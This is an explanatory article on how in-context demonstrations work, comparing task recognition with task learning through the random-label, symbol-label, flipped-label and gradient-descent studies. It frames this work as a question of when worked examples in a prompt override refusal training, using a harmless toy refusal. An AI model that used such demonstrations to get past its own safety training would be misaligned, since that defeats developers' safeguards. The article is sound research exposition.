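# Task recognition and task learning in context, and what they imply for refusal training

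## In-context learning, refusal training and the question that joins them

In-context learning is a change in a language model's answers caused by worked examples in its prompt, with no change to the model itself. Refusal training is extra training that makes a model decline certain requests. The two conflict when a prompt contains examples of something the model was trained to decline. Sometimes the model still refuses, and sometimes it complies, which is called an override. Why an override happens depends on how the examples affect the model. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about whether the examples remind the model of a task it could already do or teach it a new one.

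### How a language model comes to answer questions

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of one. Pretraining sets the network's weights, which are its billions of adjustable numbers. A program runs the network over a very large body of text and repeatedly nudges the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write an answer, the program picks a token according to the network's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

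The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Long products of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. That sum is the answer's log-probability, which is zero for an answer that is certain and more negative for less likely answers. The negative log-likelihood is the same number with its sign flipped. For example, an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 has a probability of 0.05, a log-probability of about −3.0 (in natural logarithms), and a negative log-likelihood of about 3.0. A negative log-likelihood of 7 corresponds to a probability of roughly 1 in 1,100. Pretraining lowers the negative log-likelihood across the whole body of text. After training, the same quantity measures how unlikely the model is to give a particular reply.

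The network processes text through a stack of layers. At each token's position it keeps a long list of numbers, the hidden state, which every layer adjusts. The hidden state at the last position, after the last layer, determines the probabilities for the next token. If a prompt ends with "Sentiment:", for example, that hidden state at the colon determines whether "positive" is more probable than "negative". An attention head is a component within a layer that carries information between positions. It scores the current and earlier positions for relevance, mixes their hidden states in proportion to the scores, and adds the transformed result to the hidden state at the current position. Because these contributions add up, researchers can trace part of a prediction back to single heads, as Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025) do in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*.

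Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base supplied George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar trivia, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through further training, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. The further training changed how the model used a fact that both models had.

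### Fine-tuning, and how it produces refusals

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest kind of further training. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers by minimising their negative log-likelihood. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of several answers they prefer, a second network (the reward model) is trained to predict their choices, and the language model is then updated to make its high-scoring outputs more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, drops the separate reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The main difference, according to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement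 Learning* (2026), is that supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate answers someone else wrote, while reinforcement learning updates it using what it generates itself.

The data sets can be small. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT with about 13,000 prompts for the supervised stage, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. For the largest model, the supervised and reinforcement learning stages took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for pretraining, according to figures Türkoğlu (2026) collects in *Large Language Models*.

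Refusal training uses the same tools on a chosen class of requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the traditional version, in which the model learns a boundary between requests it should fully comply with and requests it should refuse outright. The model learns this behaviour from examples, and a reward for refusing correctly then reinforces it. OpenAI moved away from this strict two-way choice with GPT-5. The newer reward multiplies a score for the output's safety by a score for its helpfulness, which allows a partial, high-level answer. The model can still refuse outright when it cannot safely meet even part of a request.

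*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate stages, on a set of unsafe requests called SORRY-Bench. An automated judge marked 39.0% of the base model's answers as unsafe, compared with 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training by DPO then raised the rate, and reinforcement learning brought it part of the way back down, to 3.9% in the finished instruction-following model.

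*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that two of the safety data sets in the OLMo 3 recipe hold 60,330 of the roughly 2.1 million examples in the supervised stage, or just under 3%. The other 97% also changed the model, so the entire fall cannot be attributed to the safety examples. The judge counted an answer as unsafe only if it gave real help with the request, so a base model could pass by going off topic, without refusing. The 39.0% therefore does not measure what the base model was able to do.

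### Examples in the prompt

None of the training above happens when someone merely types a prompt. And yet a prompt can change what a model does quite drastically. Here is a short one for labelling film reviews by sentiment:

> Review: The plot drags and half the jokes fall flat. Sentiment: negative
>
> Review: A warm, clever film with a superb cast. Sentiment: positive
>
> Review: I left the cinema grinning. Sentiment:

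The first two lines are demonstrations (or shots), each pairing an input with its output. The third is the question. A capable base model will very probably continue with "positive", although the prompt contains no instruction to label anything. Removing the demonstrations removes the effect, because the weights never changed.

The name "in-context learning" comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), whose *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* introduced GPT-3. They typically gave the model between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in its window of 2,048 tokens. Without consulting documents, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of the questions in the TriviaQA quiz correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with several. One solved trivia question does not usually contain the answer to another, so the demonstrations must have helped in some other way.

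Brown and colleagues wrote in a footnote that their terms should stay neutral on whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one seen in training. They thought tasks fell along a spectrum between the two. Unscrambling words, or using a made-up word after seeing its definition, seemed like something GPT-3 might learn from the prompt. Translation clearly had to come from pretraining, because a few sentence pairs contain too little information to teach a language. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, observe that existing theory mostly explains in-context learning as identifying a task already present in pretraining, and leaves it unclear what happens when the task was absent.

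### A model that declines to label reviews

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model to refuse sentiment labelling, so that when asked whether a review is positive or negative, it replies that it cannot help. This pointless refusal is a good test case because nobody is harmed if it fails, and the model could certainly label reviews before the fine-tuning. Researchers have run this experiment. If the prompt shows the model several labelled reviews before the next one, will it label that one? And if it does, did it learn the task from the demonstrations, or did they help it recognise a task it already knew?

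A correct label requires two things. The model has to produce a label where it would otherwise have produced a refusal, and the label has to be the right one. In probabilities:

> P(right label) = P(some label, not a refusal) × P(right label, given that it labels)

The first factor is the decision whether to answer. "Decision" here means only which kind of reply the probabilities favour, and doesn't imply that the network deliberates. The second factor is knowledge of the answer. Refusal training is meant to change the first factor but may also disturb the second.

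An invented example shows why it helps to separate how often the model labels a review from how often its labels are right. Suppose the fine-tuned model labels only 1% of reviews, and 95% of those labels are right. Its accuracy over all reviews is then just under 1%. If demonstrations raise the labeling rate to 90% and leave the accuracy of the labels unchanged, overall accuracy rises to about 86%. On a graph this would look like very fast learning, but the model refuses less often without being any better at judging reviews. If instead its labels were right 50% of the time, no better than chance with two labels, demonstrations that did nothing but end the refusals would make the model guess.

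Studies of why models refuse make a similar distinction. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, used 213 sets of closely matched questions to compare refusals caused by missing knowledge with refusals caused by policy. The replies look much alike. The two kinds also had much in common inside the six models examined, where they shared an early step towards refusing and later layers reflected the reason for it. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a third reason, that the question is too ambiguous to answer. So "I can't help with that" is weak evidence about what a model is able to do. Overturning a refusal produces a made-up answer if the model lacks the knowledge, but the model that refuses to label reviews is a policy case and does have the knowledge to answer.

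The demonstrations cannot fill that gap, at least when they concern other questions. A list of three countries and their capitals does not give the capital of a fourth. The two labelled reviews above do not mention grinning, so a model that takes grinning as a sign of pleasure learned that association in pretraining. Demonstrations can supply a format, a set of permitted labels, an indication that an answer comes next, and perhaps a rule that connects inputs with outputs. If the labels were arbitrary symbols, say a star for good reviews and a hash for bad ones, the model would have to get the pairing from the prompt, because pretraining never supplied it. Its ability to read a review and recognise it as favourable would still come from pretraining.

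This fits a common picture of fine-tuning. Rafailov and colleagues describe it as selecting desired behaviour from a model's much wider knowledge and abilities. For example, they say a model should be aware of a misconception that half the population holds, without asserting it in half of its replies. Lambert argues for a similar view, called elicitation, in which further training draws out what pretraining put in. But Lambert expects this view to hold mainly for light training recipes, as developers spend more and more computation on reinforcement learning. Refusal training for one narrow task would presumably count as light, but researchers would still need to measure in each case whether it leaves the underlying ability untouched.

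On the first account, the demonstrations help the model recognise which of the tasks it learned in pretraining, such as sentiment labelling, the present text calls for. Refusal training lowered the prior for labelling, meaning the probability the model gives to that behaviour before it has seen any demonstrations, and raised the prior for declining. Each labelled review is then evidence that this appears to be the sort of text in which labels follow reviews. With enough of that evidence, the old behaviour returns in full, because the model doesn't have to learn it from the prompt. An override that works through recognition could therefore restore a task the model already had but could not create a new one.

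On the second account, the model learns the task from the demonstrations. It works out from the pairs how outputs depend on inputs, then applies the result to the new review. The information is in which label goes with which review, and more pairs specify the rule more precisely. The prompt overrides refusal training because it supplies a rule for replying to reviews, and that rule prevails over the trained habit of declining. Whether the model had seen the task before would matter little. Demonstrations could in principle induce a mapping that refusal training never covered and pretraining never contained, though they still could not supply facts that are absent from both the prompt and the weights.

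In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) named the two processes task recognition and task learning. They hold that ordinary demonstrations with correct labels trigger both at once. If they are right, a model's switch from refusing to labeling the review correctly doesn't show which process was responsible. To find out, an experimenter has to change the demonstrations, for instance by pairing the same reviews and labels at random.

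## Recognising a task the model already knows

If someone pairs film reviews with labels at random, the pairs contain no information about which label suits which review. A model that still labels the next review correctly must have learned to do so in pretraining, and the demonstrations can only have helped it find the right task. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, called this "task location". They thought it was the main function of GPT-3's demonstrations, because simple prompts without demonstrations could match or beat prompts with them.

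### A prompt as evidence about a hidden concept

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, turned the idea into mathematics. They begin with the fact that a document usually keeps to one kind of content. A short Wikipedia biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Whatever holds such a document together they call its latent concept, latent because the text never states it. A model that predicts the next word well in pretraining has to work out the concept from the words so far, and it can do the same with a prompt:

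> Albert Einstein was German
>
> Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
>
> Marie Curie was

These lines resemble extracts from biographies, where a nationality often follows a name, and GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish".

If the possible concepts form a list, the probability of an output y is a sum over that list:

> p(y | prompt) = Σ p(y | θ, prompt) × p(θ | prompt)

The Greek letter θ stands for one concept, and Σ means adding up the products for all of them. The term p(y | θ, prompt) is the probability of the output if θ is the right concept. Under "biographies", "Polish" is a likely word after "Marie Curie was", and this is where facts from pretraining come in. The term p(θ | prompt) is the concept's posterior, meaning its probability in light of the prompt. Bayes' rule says where the posterior comes from:

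> p(θ | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | θ) × p(θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and p(θ) is the concept's prior probability. A concept therefore gets more weight the more common it was to begin with and the more probable it makes the prompt.

If each demonstration is half as probable under a rival concept as under the right one, ten demonstrations cut the rival's odds by a factor of 1,024. In general, n demonstrations multiply the rival's odds by exp(n × r), where r is the average natural logarithm of the probability ratio for one demonstration (here ln 0.5, about −0.69). As long as r is negative for every rival, adding demonstrations eventually makes the rivals' share of the sum negligible.

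However, a prompt is improbable text even under the right concept, because no biography goes straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues proved that the model can still select the right concept if each demonstration contains more evidence for it than the awkward joins between demonstrations can obscure. As the number of demonstrations grows without limit, the error then approaches the lowest achievable level. The evidence comes from all the words in a demonstration's input and output, so longer demonstrations help, and some evidence should remain even if the outputs are wrong. The proof assumes that the model already has the right concept.

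They also trained small networks on about 10 million tokens of artificial documents, which a program generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations (up to 64) and with their length, but stayed flat in a network pretrained on only one concept. The networks also failed on prompts from concepts left out of pretraining, as one would expect if demonstrations only select a concept the network already knows. However, training on so few concepts puts little pressure on a network to develop a more general way of learning from examples.

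### The random-label experiment

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested demonstrations with random labels on a large scale. They used six networks with between 774 million and 175 billion weights, the largest being GPT-3. They ran each network with two methods, and the paper counts each combination as a separate model, for a total of 12. The direct method picks the most probable label given the input, while the channel method picks the label that makes the input most probable. The 26 data sets comprised 16 classification tasks, such as sentiment or hate speech, and 10 multiple-choice tasks, although the two largest networks were tested on only six data sets. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations.

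Replacing every label in the demonstrations with a random one from the permitted set lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points in nearly all models. The average loss was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In a smaller set of tests, scores were still higher with demonstrations whose labels were all wrong than with no demonstrations. However, the wrong labels lowered the classification score of GPT-J, a network with 6 billion weights, by nearly 10 points.

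Other changes to the demonstrations hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3 to 16 points in most setups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points with the direct method. Prompts with only inputs or only labels did about as badly as prompts with no demonstrations, or worse. The demonstrations seemed to help by showing what the inputs look like, which labels are available, and that a label follows each input.

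Min and colleagues concluded that language models "do not learn new tasks at test time" if learning means capturing how inputs correspond to labels. They allowed that the models do learn under a looser definition, which includes adapting to a format and a set of labels. A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog presented the results of these experiments as evidence for Xie and colleagues' theory.

### Labels matter more than the averages suggested

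Within months, Yoo and colleagues (2022) objected in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* that an average over many data sets can hide large effects in some of them. They made increasing shares of the labels wrong on 17 classification data sets and fitted a straight line to the resulting accuracy. Accuracy fell by 0.309 points for every percentage point of wrong labels. At that rate, random labels in a two-label task, where about half are wrong, would lower accuracy by about 15 points.

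The slope varied widely. On a hate speech data set it reached 0.815, and the gap between all-correct and all-wrong labels with GPT-J was as large as 80 points. Where the slope was close to zero, the model usually did poorly on the task even with correct labels. Such tasks lower the average loss, because a model near chance has little accuracy to lose. The choice of method also explains some of the disagreement. Min and colleagues used the channel method for many of their main results, and it is less sensitive to wrong labels than the direct method.

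Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, measured the log-likelihood of the right label instead of accuracy. Accuracy depends only on which label the model ranks highest, so it can stay the same while the model becomes much less sure of the right label. They tested models from the Llama and Falcon families with every number of demonstrations that fitted in the prompt. Random labels lowered the log-likelihood in almost every case where the model could do the task. Llama 2 70B did worse on all nine tasks. On film reviews its log-likelihood dropped by 0.51, so the typical probability of the right label fell by about two fifths. The drop grew with the number of demonstrations and tended to be larger in larger models, whereas Min and colleagues had mostly used 16 demonstrations and models with under 20 billion weights.

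Kossen and colleagues also built a task that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. The inputs were private messages between two of the researchers, and each label named the message's author. All but one of the models beat chance. Pretraining may well have covered author identification in general, but the models could only have learned these two people's writing habits from the labelled messages. This result is hard to reconcile with the strict conclusion that models never learn a correspondence between inputs and labels from the prompt.

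When researchers in the same study reversed the labels, so that "negative" went with good reviews, models could follow the reversed rule better than chance, but their predictions levelled off and stayed less certain than with ordinary labels. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) likewise reports that in-context learning without fine-tuning performs poorly with reversed labels.

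Newer models show the same mixture. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on eight classification tasks. Eight correctly labelled demonstrations raised average accuracy from 69.5% to 79.3%, while reversed labels generally lowered it. The exception was a task about whether two questions mean the same thing, where accuracy rose from 40.6% without demonstrations to 78.4% with correct labels and to 71.6% with reversed ones. Since 40.6% is below the 50% expected from guessing, the demonstrations may mainly have corrected a bias toward one answer.

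A model that loses little from random labels may still be able to use the pairs. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) describes two small models, Zamba2 and Mamba2, that did only slightly better with correct labels than with random ones. When the researchers reversed the labels and scored the models on the reversed rule, both learned it. Presumably the correct pairs had added little because the models already knew the original rule.

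### Recognition defined by ignoring the pairing

Pan and colleagues gave task recognition a formal definition. Write the demonstrations as inputs x₁ to x_K with labels y₁ to y_K. A model that is only recognising the task satisfies

> p(y | x, pairs (x₁, y₁) … (x_K, y_K)) = p(y | x, inputs x₁ … x_K, labels y₁ … y_K)

On the left side of the equation, the model has the input-label pairs, and on the right it has the same inputs and labels in two separate collections. In pair-blind recognition, the prediction for the new input x is the same in both cases. Shuffling the labels among the reviews would therefore not change any of the probabilities, but replacing the reviews with recipes, or the labels with numbers, might change them a lot.

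Their random-label setting only approximates this condition, because random labels can also change how often each label occurs. This may matter slightly, since Min and colleagues found that the already small drop in performance from random labels shrank further when the labels followed the true frequencies.

Pan and colleagues tested three families of models on 16 classification data sets: GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion weights), LLaMA (7 to 65 billion) and OPT (350 million to 66 billion). With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew and as the number of demonstrations rose to 32. Even the smallest models recognised tasks to some extent. With eight demonstrations, the 350-million-weight GPT-3 beat chance by about 10 points and the OPT model of that size by about 5. In small models, correct labels gave hardly better accuracy than random ones, but the gap widened with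 larger models and more demonstrations. Pan and colleagues attributed this difference to task learning, which they measured separately by using abstract symbols as labels.

The curve is flat apparently because a few demonstrations were enough for the model to recognise the task. The definition alone does not imply a flat curve, since more reviews and labels, even unpaired, could make a model surer that the task is sentiment labelling. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, support this explanation with a measurement inside the model. They translated the hidden state at a demonstration's label into words and checked how highly a word naming the task ranked. After a list of countries and their capitals, "capital" ranked first at one of the middle layers. With meaningless labels, it did not register. When models recognised the task by this test and no demonstration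 resembled the question, a single demonstration brought most of the gain and random labels did little harm. When models failed to recognise the task, as with sorting questions by type, they copied the label of a similar demonstration if there was one, and otherwise tended to repeat the first demonstration's label.

Two findings count against a curve that stays flat indefinitely. Kossen and colleagues found a gap between correct and random labels in small models when they measured log-likelihoods, so they dispute the claim that this gap is insignificant. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (Lin and Lee, 2024) extended the random-label experiment past 32 demonstrations, using models that accept longer prompts, and found that the error rate started to climb. The flat curve therefore describes short prompts well but seems not to hold for long ones.

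It is also unclear how separate recognition and learning are as abilities. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tracked Pan and colleagues' two measures across pretraining checkpoints of several models. Accuracy with random labels and accuracy with abstract labels often moved in opposite directions, in some models more than half of the time. They call this competition, but two unrelated, fluctuating curves would also move in opposite directions about that often.

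The choice of labels still affects a model's answers even when their pairing with the inputs matters little. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, confirmed on newer models that random labels do little harm, and then gave all eight demonstrations the same label. In a task of telling dogs from cats, with every demonstration labelled "cat", six models from the Pythia, Llama and Qwen families favoured "dog" for at most 12% of the descriptions of dogs, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. With assorted nonsense words as labels, models put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and less than 0.2% on "dog". In one Llama model that Liu examined, the middle layers still favoured the right animal under identical labels, but later layers overrode this. The model evidently had the knowledge to answer correctly, but the prompt prevented it from using that knowledge in its answer.

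Liu argues that the nonsense result is inconsistent with Xie and colleagues' theory because a Bayesian learner should find varied nonsense uninformative. This seems too quick, because even if eight answers from a short list of strange words reveal nothing about dogs, they are strong evidence that the next answer will also come from the list.

### Two meanings of recognition

Xie and colleagues' theory and Pan and colleagues' definition are both called recognition. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024), for example, uses "skill recognition" for Bayesian selection of something learned in pretraining. But Bayesian selection uses whatever distinguishes one known task from another, including how inputs are paired with labels, which is sometimes the only thing that distinguishes them.

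An invented example shows the difference. The inputs are animals, the outputs are "yes" and "no", and the model knows two tasks of this form:

| Animal | Is it a mammal? | Does it live in water? |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | yes | yes |
| Trout | no | yes |
| Horse | yes | no |
| Sparrow | no | no |

A prompt gives all four animals with the answers to the water question, then asks about a salmon. Under pair-blind recognition, the model can use only the four animals, two yeses and two noes. Both tasks fit these equally well, so if they have equal priors, the model gives "yes" a probability of 50%. Forty animals would not help if both tasks still produced equal numbers of yeses and noes.

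For Bayesian selection, this example assumes that under either task an answer follows the rule 90% of the time and is a slip otherwise. The dolphin and the sparrow have the same answer in both columns, so they don't help distinguish the tasks. "Trout: yes" has a probability of 0.9 under the water task and 0.1 under the mammal task, a ratio of nine to one, and so does "horse: no". Together they make the water task 81 times as probable as the mammal task, and the probability of "yes" for the salmon is about 89%. Four more animals with the same mix of answers would raise the odds to 6,561 to one. If the dolphin and the horse swap answers, the trout still favours the water task but the horse favours the mammal task, so the odds return to even and the probability of "yes" drops back to 50%, whereas under pair-blind recognition the swap makes no difference.

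The model learned no new task in any of these cases. So when scrambling the pairs changes a model's answers, this rules out recognition that ignores the pairing, but the model may still have been choosing between two mappings it already knew rather than learning a new one.

Flat accuracy with random labels doesn't establish pair-blind recognition either, because a Bayesian selector could also go on labelling by sentiment for some time. Few familiar tasks put "positive" and "negative" after film reviews, and sentiment labelling is by far the most common. Reversed sentiment starts with a very low prior, and random pairs support it no more often than they count against it. A likelier rival in the long run is that the labels are arbitrary. On the assumptions above, a random pair fits arbitrary labelling better than sentiment by a factor of about 1.7 on average. If the odds started at 1,000 to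 one against arbitrary labelling, about 14 random pairs would make the two equally likely. Kossen and colleagues mention that capable models might notice random answers and imitate them, which would also explain the damage they saw building up in longer prompts.

In Lin and Lee's own theory, demonstrations can both re-weight groups of known tasks (selection) and shift the tasks within a group towards what the prompt shows (learning). Selection dominates with few demonstrations and learning with many. To illustrate this, they gave GPT-4 demonstrations of a "biased" addition whose answers were not the true sums. After two demonstrations, the error rate against true addition had fallen from 75.0% to 33.9%, although the prompt never showed true addition. After 16, it was back up to 85.1%, and the error rate against the biased rule had fallen from 100% to 16.8%. GPT-4 apparently moved towards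 true addition first and the biased rule later. This might still be selection, if GPT-4 could already represent biased addition but gave it a tiny prior. Pan and colleagues likewise concede that what looks like learning in their own results could be an advanced form of recognition.

The model that refuses to label reviews can either label or refuse, so even a wrong label counts as evidence against refusing. Scrambling the labels should therefore do little to weaken the demonstrations' effect under both meanings of recognition. The two meanings differ on how much the number of demonstrations matters. Under Bayesian selection, each demonstration multiplies the odds against refusing, a pattern researchers have since fitted with a Bayesian scaling law. A refusal with a strong prior could therefore survive five labelled reviews but end after fifty. If recognition instead improves as little with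 more demonstrations as Pan and colleagues measured, the first few reviews should have nearly all the effect that demonstrations can have.

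## Learning a new mapping from the examples

Random labels make the pairing of reviews and labels in the demonstrations useless. The reverse experiment keeps the pairing but uses labels with no relevant meaning, for instance by marking every favourable review "1" and every unfavourable one "0". If a model then labels well over half of new reviews correctly, it must have learned the rule from the pairs, which supports the learning account.

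### Labels with no meaning of their own

Even digits are not quite neutral labels, because models tend to use "0" for negative. Pan and colleagues therefore randomly reassigned the symbols to classes for every prompt and removed any wording that described the task. A model that ignores how the examples pair inputs with symbols can then only score at chance, even if it understands the inputs.

Small models gained almost nothing from extra demonstrations in this setting. Large models became more accurate with more demonstrations, and the gains were steeper in larger models. With few demonstrations, correct abstract labels mostly gave lower accuracy than random natural ones, but at 32 demonstrations the largest models did much better with the abstract labels. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and the 66-billion-parameter OPT needed only 16 demonstrations to do as well with abstract labels as with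 correct natural ones. The largest LLaMA model did not do as well with abstract labels as with correct natural ones, though its accuracy with abstract labels was still rising.

Random natural labels have a meaning but no useful pairing with the inputs, while abstract labels have a useful pairing but no meaning. The crossover therefore suggests that in large models the pairing eventually helps more than the meaning. Part of the crossover may also come from wrong pairs misleading models that use pairs, since the ability that raises a model's score with abstract labels also holds down its score with random ones.

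Pretraining still affected the results. Digits and letters worked better than characters such as "@" and "#", perhaps because they are more common in ordinary text. Accuracy also rose faster for sentiment than for judging whether one sentence follows from another, which is a harder task.

Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran a similar test with "foo" and "bar" as labels. On one sentence-inference data set, Google's PaLM scored near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion weights, and well above chance with 540 billion. They also tried a task with arbitrary classes, in which each input was a list of 16 numbers and the label depended on which side of an invented boundary the list fell. The largest model in OpenAI's Codex family beat chance by 19 percentage points, and the smaller ones by at most 9. The number task gives stronger evidence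 of learning than the review task, where a model that can already tell praise from criticism only has to attach new names to the two.

### Labels with the wrong meaning

Flipped labels are harder still, because the demonstrations support one answer and the ordinary meaning of the words supports the other. Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels in two-class tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class, and scored the answers against the true labels. A model that follows the demonstrations should therefore score below 50% once most labels are flipped.

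Flipping the labels in the examples hardly changed the accuracy of small models. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% when all of them were flipped, so its answers matched the flipped rule on 77.5% of the questions. If it had followed the flipped rule as accurately as the correct one, it would have scored 9.7%. The original GPT-3 models dropped only to about chance, as if the examples had cancelled the labels' old meaning without replacing it. Nearly all models did better when the labels were replaced with "foo" and "bar" than when they were flipped, as one would expect if evidence from the prompt has to overcome a prior.

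Wei and colleagues then compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, the same model after instruction tuning (fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions). Flan-PaLM was better at learning arbitrary labels. Its 8-billion-weight version beat the PaLM of the same size by 9.6 points and nearly matched the 62-billion-weight PaLM. But with all labels flipped, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no version of Flan-PaLM fell meaningfully below 50%. Instruction tuning had strengthened both learning from the pairs and the influence of the labels' prior meanings, the latter more.

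This result may not hold for instruction tuning in general. text-davinci-002, which flipped so readily, belongs to the InstructGPT family and so had also been fine-tuned. The training data also matter. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on tasks whose labels are arbitrary symbols, which forces them to use the demonstrations. When scored on the flipped rule, instruction-tuned models did much worse than chance, while symbol-tuned models reached chance or slightly above it, although their fine-tuning had included no flipped labels. So fine-tuning can make it harder or easier for demonstrations to override a prior. Neither study trained models to refuse, but refusal training also uses fine-tuning to strengthen one way of responding.

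### How a network with fixed weights could learn

These experiments show that answers depend on the pairs, but do not explain how a network could extract a rule from them in a forward pass (a single run of the network over the prompt). Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) studied this in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, from scratch and without text, so they controlled everything it had seen. Each training prompt listed inputs and outputs of a newly drawn linear function, which multiplies each of 20 input numbers by its own weight and adds the results. The network had to predict the next output.

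After training, the network could do this for functions it had not been trained on. With 20 examples, the minimum needed to determine 20 unknown weights, its error was 0.02, on a scale where always answering zero scores about 1. With 40 examples, the error was 0.0006. The network must have been computing a fit to the examples, because recalling a function from training could not have produced errors this low. It had been trained on 32 million functions, and even the closest of them to a new function would have given an error of about 0.2. When Garg and colleagues used only 10,000 functions for training, the closest match would have given an error of about 0.5, yet the network did about as well as before.

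von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a mechanism. Gradient descent is the procedure that training itself uses: it works out how the error would change with each weight, then moves the weights a step in the direction that reduces it. They showed that one simplified attention layer can produce the same prediction as one such step on a small linear model, with the demonstrations as the training data.

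The case of a single input number is small enough to work by hand. The rule is y = w × x, and the model has to find w. There are two demonstrations, (1, 2) and (2, 4), so the right w is 2. The question is x = 3. The error to reduce is

> L(w) = 1/(2N) × Σ (w × xᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of demonstrations. One step of gradient descent changes w to

> w − η × (1/N) × Σ (w × xᵢ − yᵢ) × xᵢ

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Start from w = 0 and take η = 0.4. The first demonstration contributes (0 − 2) × 1 = −2 and the second (0 − 4) × 2 = −8. Their average is −5, so w moves from 0 to 0.4 × 5 = 2. The error falls from 5 to 0, and the prediction for x = 3 is 6.

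The same prediction can be written without w:

> prediction = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ × (xᵢ × x)

An attention head can compute this directly. It multiplies the question's input by each demonstration's input, which gives the scores 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6. It then weights the demonstrations' outputs by these scores and adds them, which gives 2 × 3 + 4 × 6 = 30. Multiplying by η/N, or 0.2, gives 6. The network's own weights stay fixed, and the head never has to compute w explicitly.

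Swapping the two outputs, so that the demonstrations are (1, 4) and (2, 2), changes the prediction to 0.2 × (4 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 4.8. Pair-blind recognition would have given the same answer both times, because the swap changes only which input goes with which output.

A network with more layers can take more steps. With a learning rate of 0.2, one layer would move w to 1 and a second would move it to 1.5. However, the learning rate is part of the network's fixed weights, and a rate that works for some inputs fails on others. If the demonstrations were (2, 4) and (4, 8), the rule would be the same, but a rate of 0.4 would move w to 8.

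von Oswald and colleagues also trained such layers on random regression problems, to see whether training would find this solution. After a correction for scale, the weights of a trained single layer matched the ones they had constructed by hand. The trained layer also went wrong in the same way as gradient descent when the inputs were larger than in training, which would be an odd coincidence if it were using a different method. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) supplies a proof that one gradient step is the best solution available to a single layer of this kind on such data. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent and matched a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step.

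These linear layers are a simplification. They omit softmax, which ordinary attention uses to turn the relevance scores into positive shares that add up to one. With softmax and the other usual components restored, trained networks still resembled gradient descent, but less closely.

### Whether language models work this way

A transformer can therefore learn a rule during a forward pass, but a language model trained on web text may not. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that the networks in these experiments were trained only on input-output sequences from the same kind of task they were later tested on. Ordinary text contains few such sequences.

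They also doubt that the constructed weights resemble real ones. In a model with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the constructed matrices would have to be zero, and the real matrices are much less sparse. The constructed weights also assume a fixed number of demonstrations (the N in η/N), but a language model has to handle prompts of any length.

Another objection is that language models are sensitive to the order of their demonstrations, while the sum in the worked example comes to 30 in any order. On a news classification task, Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA 7B's predictions varied more across ten orderings of eight demonstrations than when they fine-tuned the model on the same eight, even with variants of gradient descent that depend on order.

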